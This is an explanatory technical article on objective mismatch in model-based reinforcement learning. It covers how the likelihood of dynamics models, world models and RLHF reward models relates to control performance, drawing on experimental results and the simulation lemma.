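# When accurate learned models make poor controllers in model-based reinforcement learning

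## What are dynamics models and reward models, and how are they used?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and it uses those predictions to decide what to do. Better predictions often do not lead to better decisions. A similar problem has appeared in the training of language models, which uses a learned scorer instead of a learned predictor.

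### States, rewards and values

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The environment's dynamics are the physics that determines how fast the room warms or cools. We write them as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action.

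This way of writing down a problem is called a Markov decision process. It assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A thermometer reading alone might not be enough. If the radiator stays hot for ten minutes after the heater goes off, for example, the state would also have to include the radiator's temperature.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it maps each state to a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the usual measure of this is the return:

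$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, later rewards count more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thermostat that keeps the room in the right band forever gets a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, $J(\pi)$.

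The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. It obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is a possible next state. The inner sum averages the value of $s'$ over the possible next states, and the outer sum averages over the policy's possible actions. The value of a state is therefore the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

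In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent on a grid moves north, south, east or west with equal probability, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The four neighbours of the centre square have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, and moving to any of them gives zero reward. Their average is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the centre square's value of 0.7.

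To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, we replace the average over actions with a maximum. The bracketed quantity then uses the best policy's value function and equals the action value $Q(s,a)$. In each state $s$, the best policy takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$.

### Fitting a dynamics model and acting on it

The agent does not know $p$. Model-free methods estimate the average over next states directly from real experience. Model-based methods instead learn a dynamics model $p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$, an approximation of $p$ that is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and draw next states from it. The main advantage is that simulated steps can replace some of the steps on a real robot or in a real chemical plant, which are slow and sometimes dangerous.

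The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic algorithm as a loop. The agent acts in the environment and records each state, action, reward and next state in a dataset. It then updates the model on the enlarged dataset, updates the policy using the model, and acts again. The survey assumes the reward function is known, so only the dynamics need learning.

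Most algorithms update the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that give the highest probability to the transitions the agent recorded. Suppose the room is at 65°F with the heater on, and the model's prediction for the next reading is a bell curve centred on 66°F. The model then assigns a high probability to a reading of 66.1°F and a low one to 69°F. Training adds up the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the recorded readings over the whole dataset and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total. When the width of the bell curve is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the squared error of the prediction.

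The usual justification for training this way is the simulation lemma, which puts an upper limit on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. In Wei and colleagues' version, this limit shrinks as the model's error on the collected data shrinks and as the policy gets closer to the one that collected the data.

There are two main ways to turn a dynamics model into behaviour. The more common, according to Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021) in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, is to plan online, while acting. At each time step, a planner proposes many sequences of future actions, simulates each in the model from the current state, and adds up the predicted rewards. A popular search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples a batch of sequences at random, keeps the best few, samples a new batch resembling those, and repeats. The agent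 then carries out only the first action of the best sequence found, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model-predictive control. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) says it compensates well for errors in the model. This makes sense because each new plan starts from a real observation, so earlier prediction errors do not carry over into it.

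The other way is to train a policy on simulated experience, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. A Dyna agent uses each real transition both to improve its model and to update its value function or policy directly. Between real steps, it draws imagined transitions from the model and learns from them with the same update rule. Acting is fast because the agent only looks up what its policy prescribes, whereas model-predictive control needs a new search at every step. However, errors in the model get built into the policy, and Sutton's abstract already described learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect". Model-based policy optimization, a later descendant of Dyna, keeps its simulated sequences short for this reason, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains.

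### Two objectives

Whichever of these methods the agent uses, it solves two optimisation problems in turn. With a planner that looks $T$ steps ahead, they are:

$$\text{Model:}\quad \max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Controller:}\quad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big]$$

On the left, $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, and there is no reward term. On the right, $\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}$ is an average over the futures that the model predicts, and the planner treats $\theta$ as fixed. For a Dyna agent, the left-hand side is the same, but the right-hand side is the expected return of its policy. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for training a model for one objective, such as likelihood,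 and then using it for another, such as return.

In the thermostat example, prediction errors of the same size can affect reward differently. Suppose a model's predictions are one degree too low in two situations that are equally common in the data. In the first, the room is at 50°F. The error is harmless because the heater should be on whether the next reading will be 51°F or 52°F. In the second, the room is at 71.5°F, and leaving the heater on would push it to 72.5°F, outside the rewarded band. The model predicts 71.5°F, so the planner leaves the heater on and the agent loses reward. If the bell curve has the same width in both situations, the two errors lower the model's likelihood by the same amount.

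A perfect model would avoid this problem because it would work equally well for any objective. But Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments, a model's error may never reach zero, even with unlimited data, because the network cannot represent the true dynamics exactly. The training objective determines where the remaining error occurs.

### Reward models for language models

The reward for a thermostat is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how helpful an answer to a question is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns a reward function from people's choices between answers.

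The language model is now the policy. The state is a prompt $x$, and the action is a complete response $y$. In the standard setup the response does not determine the next prompt, so each episode is one step long, with no dynamics to learn and no reason to discount. The reward does have to be learned, whereas in model-based control the designer usually supplies the reward and the agent has to learn the dynamics.

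Before RLHF starts, developers normally fine-tune the language model on examples of good responses. That version becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred, and train a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ on them. This is typically another language model (with parameters $\phi$) that has a small extra layer to output a single score. To connect scores to choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

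$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

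$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points below. Minimising the average loss is again maximum likelihood, but on preferences instead of transitions. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every response's score would not change it.

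*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, from the ground-truth reward, which is the unknown quantity that the preferences are supposed to reflect. Developers want to increase the ground-truth reward but can only optimise the proxy. The same is true of other learned evaluators, such as a language model prompted to act as a judge and pick the better of two responses, or a verifier trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem ends in the right answer.

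The next step is to train the policy against the reward model, usually with a policy-gradient method. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses scoring above some baseline (the average of the batch, say) become more likely and the rest less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are well-known versions. Left to itself this process can push the language model a long way from where it started, so the objective normally includes a penalty:

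$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows large when $P$, the policy in training, often produces responses that $Q$, the reference policy, would almost never produce. People call it a distance, although it is not symmetric. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nathan Lambert, who led the 2020 paper on objective mismatch, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

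The problem even has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the ideal policy is the reference policy with its responses reweighted by score. If one response scores $\beta$ points higher than another, the reweighting multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e$, about 2.7. When $\beta$ is small, minor differences in score have large effects. Nobody can compute this distribution, because that would require scoring every possible response, and policy-gradient training only approximates it.

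Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. It generates $N$ responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model's parameters don't change. There is no selection at $N = 1$, and increasing $N$ makes the optimisation stronger. A related method, rejection sampling, also fine-tunes the language model on the selected responses.

In both settings, developers fit a function to recorded data, and an optimiser searches for whatever that function rates most highly. The function is fitted to the data on average, but the optimiser selects its extreme values and cannot distinguish good actions from ones the function overrates. Model exploitation occurs when a planner or policy picks an action because the model overrates it. The model-based loop offers some protection because the agent returns to the real environment every round, and plans that fail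 there become new training data. The standard recipe for language models, as Razin and colleagues describe it, has no such step. Developers first train or choose a reward model, then optimise the policy against it.

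## How well does prediction accuracy track control performance?

In their 2020 paper on objective mismatch, Lambert and colleagues measured how well each of many dynamics models predicted, let a planner act with each one, and compared the prediction scores with the rewards. In these tests, likelihood was at best a moderate guide to reward. Results from later work with larger models are more mixed, and much depends on how researchers define accuracy and where they measure it.

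### Likelihood and reward in two simulated tasks

The 2020 experiments used two standard simulated problems. In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole upright, and the best possible score is about 180. In half-cheetah, the agent drives the joints of a two-legged runner, and expert episodes score above 10,000. The models came from PETS, a 2018 algorithm that fits neural networks by maximum likelihood and plans with the cross-entropy method. Lambert and colleagues gathered 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and averaged each model's reward over 10 trials.

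They then calculated each model's likelihood on three datasets. The first came from high-scoring expert episodes. The second was on-policy data, which PETS had collected for itself while learning. The third covered the whole range of states and actions, with an even grid in cartpole and random samples in half-cheetah. If better prediction always meant better control, the correlation between likelihood and reward would be close to 1. Lambert and colleagues found these correlations instead:

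| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert episodes | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy data | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cartpole, the correlation falls as the data spread over more of the state space. This makes sense because an agent balancing a pole never visits most of the grid, so accuracy there doesn't affect its reward. In half-cheetah, expert data gave the weakest correlation of the three, which does not fit this pattern. The rewards there formed two separate clusters, which Lambert and colleagues connect to a failure in early trials that the agent could not recover from.

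The mismatch also appeared during the training of a single model. Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on the grid data and tested the controller after every epoch (one pass through the training data). With networks that predict a probability distribution, as in PETS, reward rose to a high level and later fell, while error on held-out validation data was still falling slowly at epoch 500. The usual practice of keeping the model version with the lowest validation error would have missed a better controller from earlier in training.

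Validating the same grid-trained models with on-policy data would have given some warning, because their error on that data started to rise before the reward dropped. Calculating likelihood on whole trajectories instead of randomly shuffled transitions also raised its correlation with reward slightly in both tasks. A planner chooses between whole simulated trajectories, so this likelihood comes closer to measuring how useful the model is for planning.

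### Changing where the errors fall

A correlation between accuracy and reward across trained models can help an engineer choose a model, but it doesn't show that accuracy causes higher reward. PETS collects more data as it runs, so its later models tend to have both higher likelihood and higher reward, even if the likelihood doesn't affect the reward. The size of the correlation also depends on which models are sampled, because if they are all already good, chance differences in reward can hide any effect of accuracy. To isolate that effect, experimenters have to change accuracy while holding everything else fixed. They also have to change other factors at a fixed level of accuracy to learn what else affects reward.

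Lambert and colleagues took the second approach with one cartpole model that had a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for values that lowered the reward and heavily penalizing any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on on-policy data rose slightly. The planner produced similar action sequences with the original and adjusted models, apart from a peak at the 25th time step.

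A model can therefore have excellent likelihood and still be a poor basis for control. This search was designed to find such a model, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

Lambert and colleagues also tried to shift the errors in a helpful direction, by making training concentrate on the states that matter. They sampled 25 million transitions from across cartpole's state and action space and measured each one's distance $d^*$ from the nearest point on an expert trajectory. They then multiplied the training loss of each transition by a weight that shrinks with this distance, where $c$ is a constant:

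$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

They trained models on between 10 and 2,500 of these transitions, with and without the weights. Reweighting improved reward with small training sets but made the results more variable with larger ones.

This first attempt has serious limits. It requires the optimal trajectory in advance, which makes a planner much less necessary. Reward also fell when all the training data lay very close to that trajectory, because the planner's search is partly random and the model predicted poorly once the agent strayed. Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid the need for an expert, but Lambert and colleagues expected it to work badly because it would favour states near the target and neglect those the agent has to pass through on the way.

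Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, systematically varied where the errors fell. In their environment, an 8-by-8 grid, the agent must fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve variables describe the state. Six matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which include a colour and the positions of two moving objects, affect neither the reward nor the variables that matter.

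Of the 55 models in this study, 48 are synthetic and seven are trained neural networks. Wang and colleagues made the synthetic models by adding random noise to each state predicted by the grid's true rules. They combined eight noise levels for the relevant variables with six for the irrelevant ones.

They scored each model on simulated sequences of $H = 10$ steps. If $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of variable $j$ at step $t$, and $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the model's prediction, then the score is

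$$E = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\Big]$$

With equal weights $w_j$ on all 12 variables, this is the total error. Setting the weights of the six irrelevant variables to zero gives what they call decision-relevant prediction error. Equal weights on the six relevant variables worked just as well as weighting each one by how much it affects the optimal value.

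A good error measure should have a rank correlation with success close to −1, meaning that models with lower error almost always succeed more often. Across the 55 models, the rank correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Two of the models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The first had all of its added noise on irrelevant variables and reached the goal 97% of the time, the same as a perfect model. The second had most of its noise on relevant variables and reached the goal 37% of the time. Among the 77 pairs of models whose total errors agreed to within 10%, the difference in decision-relevant error predicted the difference in success with a correlation of 0.97.

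Some of this follows from the study's design. The planner reads only the six relevant variables, so noise on the others cannot affect it, which Wang and colleagues accept is true by definition. The weak result for total error also depends on the noise levels they chose. Among the eight models with no added noise on irrelevant variables, success falls from 97% to 37% as total error rises from 0.020 to 0.138, and total error ranks the models as well as decision-relevant error does. Total error predicts success poorly across the full set because the noise on irrelevant variables varies so widely, up to levels where it far exceeds all other error. The experiment shows that where errors occur can matter far more than their total size, but whether it does in practice depends on where trained models make their errors.

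Among the seven trained networks, however, both error measures had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do better. A useful error measure would have a negative correlation, though seven networks are too few to conclude much from this result. The network trained without the irrelevant variables had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulated states drifted away from anything in its training data.

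A model can have a small average error over thousands of ordinary steps and still fail at the one step that decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues trained another network, separate from the seven, on purely random actions, which rarely include picking up the key. Its average error was small on every variable, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. In its simulations, the door therefore never opened and the agent never reached the goal.

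The measure also requires someone to know which variables are relevant. The designer of a gridworld has a complete list, unlike the designer of a household robot. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from data by fitting a value function and checking how much its output changed when they altered each variable. The estimates put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure did no better than total error. Adding one irrelevant variable, colour, to the correct six weakened the correlation on the synthetic models from −0.98 to −0.45.

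### Larger models trained on video

Many robotics researchers now train dynamics models that predict video, and call them world models. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained one with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from simulated control tasks. They then adapted it to 10 new tasks, using 50 recorded episodes per task from different sources, and planned with each adapted version using the cross-entropy method.

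The table gives two scores for each version. The prediction score is in decibels, where each 10 dB means roughly a tenfold reduction in squared pixel error. Repeating the last frame scores zero. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts at random gets 0.118.

| Source of extra training data | Prediction score (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
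| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Exploration aimed at the model's weak spots | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Among the six versions with extra data, better prediction mostly went with better planning. The model with no extra data (first row) was an exception. Its squared error in predicting video was about thirty times that of the model trained on random actions (a gap of about 15 dB), yet it planned slightly better. Each planning score rests on only three episodes per task, so the difference between 0.276 and 0.228 may be chance, but the large reduction in pixel error brought no visible benefit to planning.

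A likely reason is that the decoder, which turns the model's internal codes into images, had never been trained on the new scenes. It could not accurately redraw the current frame, so any pixel-based score would be poor. But the planner searches over the codes, which may still have contained enough information to be useful.

The ranking by accuracy also depended on the test videos. The model trained on human play predicted better than the one trained on expert data on a mixture of expert and human episodes, but worse on expert episodes alone. The two models had identical planning scores. Hansen and Wang point out that planning for a task mostly tests the model in a narrow region of states, while a test set may cover a much wider one. They also caution that their results come from simulated tasks and may not extend to much larger models or to real robots.

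*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video that looks better leads to better decisions. The tests ran in a closed loop, where the agent replans from real observations, as in model-predictive control. In one task, the agent moves through a simulated building to identify an object that may be partly hidden. It succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, used as released. SVD, a generator about a tenth of the size, reached 61.0% after further training on video labelled with the agent's actions. Across the models in this task, a high score for visual quality did not guarantee a high success rate.

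They did find a positive relationship between success and controllability, which is how well the predicted motion matches the intended action. They calculate controllability by comparing predicted images with the true ones. Their visual quality score makes no such comparison, because it averages two programs that rate how attractive and how clean an image is. So in this experiment success tracked a measure of accuracy but not a measure of appearance. High visual quality didn't prevent success either, since the best result in the task, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator with no extra training.

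The benefits were smaller when the agent had to move objects with a robot arm. The best world model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects. The same world model helped a weaker starting policy much more, raising its success from 24.0% to 44.7%. Comparing world models only by final success rates would therefore measure the policy as well.

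Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, combined 16 measures of generated video into one score and applied it to 14 world models. The score's correlation was 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with success when the models generated training data for a robot policy, and 0.360 with success when they planned the robot's actions. But the planning tests covered only two tasks and six models, and with six data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The score also mixes visual appeal with accuracy, since one of its components compares the robot arm's path with the true path. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, how plausible a video looks is a weak indicator of its usefulness for control, and that consistency with the robot's actions is a better one.

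### Where accuracy helps, and where it stops helping

The strongest evidence that a video model can predict real results comes from policy evaluation, in which researchers run an existing policy inside the model to estimate how well it would perform in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) tested this on 12 combinations of policy and task. Success rates in its world model had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano, two other world models given the same test.

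Policy evaluation is easier than planning in one respect, because the policies already exist and no optimiser is searching for actions that the model overrates. A model can therefore be good enough to compare existing policies but not to plan with. A good result in one setting may also not transfer to another. Shang and colleagues found a strong correlation for Ctrl-World in their own tests, which compared five policies in a simulator.

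Predicted success rates can also correlate strongly with real ones while being consistently biased. In *ProWorld*, a version trained without failed attempts had a correlation of 0.93, only slightly lower than the version trained with them. But the line fitted to its results implies that a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Adding failed attempts to the training data reduced this to about 11%. Shang and colleagues saw the same optimism in both models they tested as evaluators, and suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful episodes. Such a bias matters little when choosing between two policies, but a lot when deciding whether a policy is safe enough to use.

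In some settings, accuracy is simply not what limits performance. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined methods that use a dynamics model to train a value function. The agent simulates $H$ steps ahead from a state and adds up the rewards, then uses its current value function to estimate the rest:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1} + \gamma^H V(s_{t+H})$$

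The result becomes a training target for the value function at $s_t$. An inaccurate model predicts the wrong rewards and final state, so we might expect the agent to learn much faster with a better model. An experiment tested this by replacing the learned model with an oracle, which has no prediction error.

The agent learned about as quickly from the learned models as from the oracle. An extended version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), found that the oracle gave only a marginal advantage over learned models that simulated the same number of steps. Simulating more steps with the oracle helped, but each additional step helped less than the one before. Methods that extend the target in a similar way without a dynamics model did about as well, with less computation.

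Better prediction did no harm here, but it brought little benefit because something else limited the agent's performance. In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training a model to predict better could make control worse. The evidence about cause is unusually clean here because the experimenters changed the accuracy and kept the learning method the same. The conclusion covers only this family of methods, in continuous control tasks with deterministic dynamics. A planner that searches through thousands of action sequences has many more chances to find a model's errors than an agent that simulates a few steps from states it has already visited.

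### Stating the decision before testing the model

A single accuracy score cannot show whether a model is good if the relevance of its errors depends on the task. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second task to their grid, in which a previously irrelevant colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard. They compared a model with noise on the colour to one with a similar amount of noise on a variable that was still irrelevant. Both models had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with noise on the colour succeeded only 82% of the time, although its total error was slightly lower than the other model's.

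Lambert and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2020. They took models trained on the standard cartpole task, where the cart should stay at the centre of the track, and used them to move the cart to other positions. The models worked well for nearby targets and worse for distant ones, which the training data barely covered.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers specify a "decision contract" before evaluating a world model. The contract would list the policies the model has to handle, the value functions it has to support and the outcomes it has to predict. Researchers would then measure accuracy relative to that list. The proposal draws on earlier work on value equivalence, the idea that a model only needs to give the right value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

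The appropriate test depends on how the model will be used. For comparing existing policies, Yu and colleagues would check whether the model ranks them correctly and estimates their values well. For planning, they put more weight on whether predictions respond correctly to different actions and whether long simulations end in the right outcome. For training a new policy inside the model, their main concerns are whether the policy can exploit the model's errors and whether the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable in unfamiliar states. They accept video quality as a measure for models meant to generate video.

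Yu and colleagues criticise current research because papers often support a claim about one use of a model with evidence about another. They arrange the types of evidence on a ladder of eight levels, from visual plausibility at the bottom to usefulness for optimising a policy at the top. For example, a paper that reports attractive video and concludes that the model will help robots act is using low-level evidence to support a high-level claim. They warn against treating the ladder as a single scale because its levels measure several different things.

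This seems a sensible practice, and it would have made several of the results above easier to interpret. It will be harder to apply when training a new policy than when comparing existing ones, because a new policy cannot be listed in advance and training may lead it to states that nobody thought to put in the contract. For this case, Yu and colleagues propose reporting an "exploitability gap", which measures how much an optimiser takes advantage of a model's over-optimism. Naming the outcomes that matter is also difficult when the task is complicated, as the failed attempt to estimate relevance in the gridworld suggests.

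## Why does a planner fail with an accurate model?

Suppose an agent must choose once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2 with probability 0.9 and -20 with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. The agent should choose the safe action. The next state also contains a bit that never affects the reward but that a model could predict perfectly from the current state.

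Model A predicts the bit perfectly but gives the disaster a probability of only 0.02. Model B gives the disaster its true probability of 0.1 but guesses the bit, assigning 0.5 to each value. On transitions that follow the risky action, their average log-likelihoods are:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.9\ln 0.98 + 0.1\ln 0.02 \approx -0.41 \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad 0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + \ln 0.5 \approx -1.02$$

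| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | −0.41 | −1.02 |
| Predicted value of the risky action | 1.56 | −0.2 |
| Planner's choice | Risky | Safe |
| Average reward in reality | −0.2 | 1 |

Model A has by far the higher likelihood, and the planner picks the best action under each model. Yet the agent loses an average of 1.2 per choice when it acts on Model A.

This happens because an error's effect on likelihood has little to do with its effect on reward. Guessing the bit lowers Model B's average log-likelihood by 0.69 but doesn't reduce its reward. Underestimating the probability of disaster lowers Model A's average log-likelihood by only 0.08, compared with a model that gets everything right, but it makes the planner choose the risky action instead of the safe one. Model A could estimate that probability at 1 in 26,000 and still match Model B's likelihood, whereas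 the planner needs an estimate above 1 in 22 to choose the safe action.

### Limited capacity and irrelevant detail

A model with enough capacity would predict both the bit and the disaster correctly and have a higher likelihood than A or B. But often the true process is not among the models that training could produce, which statisticians call misspecification. Maximum likelihood then selects the model that gains the most log-probability, regardless of which predictions the gain comes from.

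Irrelevant detail can account for most of a model's prediction loss. Suppose a model predicts video of a robot catching a ball in front of moving trees. The trees may fill thousands of pixels and the ball a few dozen, so better predictions of the leaves reduce a loss summed over pixels more than better predictions of the ball do.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al.) points out that even large model errors can be harmless if they occur in states the policy never visits.

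### Rare events and data from other policies

Model A's estimate of 0.02 could also come from a small sample. If the agent tries the risky action 10 times, it has a 35% chance of seeing no disaster. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then zero, and the planner values the risky action at 2. After 100 tries, the chance that the estimate is low enough to mislead the planner is about 2%. The gridworld network that never learned to predict picking up the key had a similar problem, because its training data rarely contained the decisive event.

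The policy that collected the data determines how many times the risky action was tried. A cautious policy that takes the risky action once in every 100 choices needs about 10,000 transitions to try it 100 times. Model A's error about the disaster then lowers its average log-likelihood over the whole dataset by less than 0.001. If the policy never takes the risky action, the data contain no information about it. The network still predicts the action's outcome, but no validation set drawn from the same data can check that prediction.

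*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) found in experiments on simulated robots that a model's accuracy depends on the distribution of its training data, which may not match the task. This is a problem for a planner, which is meant to find better behaviour than the data contains. The better the plan, the more likely it is to pass through states where the model had little training data.

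### What the simulation lemma guarantees

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma, the usual justification for training by likelihood, in 2002. Wei and colleagues give it in a form that allows for data from a different policy. Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the model and $J(\pi)$ for its expected return in reality. Then:

$$|J_\theta(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{model}}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

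$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single reward. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions, over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. $\epsilon_\pi$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the new policy and the data-collecting policy in any state.

The connection to likelihood comes from writing out the first of these divergences:

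$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s' \mid s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and the second is the expected log-likelihood. Raising it therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount and tightens the bound. This holds for every reward function with magnitude at most $R_{\max}$, so likelihood is a sensible objective when the model's task is still unknown.

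However, the guarantee is very weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, and a model error of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the first term alone is about 1,400. No return can exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. For the first term to be at most 10, the model error would have to fall to about 0.0000005 nats.

The bound is so large because it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 here. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ reflects the number of steps at which the model can go wrong, and the other reflects how much future reward each mistake can affect. The square root increases the bound further, because a divergence of only 0.01 nats allows the model to put up to 7% of the probability on the wrong next states.

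The second term grows as the new policy moves away from the old one, and a divergence of 0.01 nats between them adds another 2,800. Keeping this term small requires changing the policy very little, which Wei and colleagues note conflicts with improving it quickly. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020), the source of this form of the lemma, also analyses a different, adversarial method of training the model. This method trains a classifier to distinguish simulated experience from real experience, and trains the model to generate experience that the classifier mistakes for real. The resulting bound is linear, whereas earlier bounds were quadratic.

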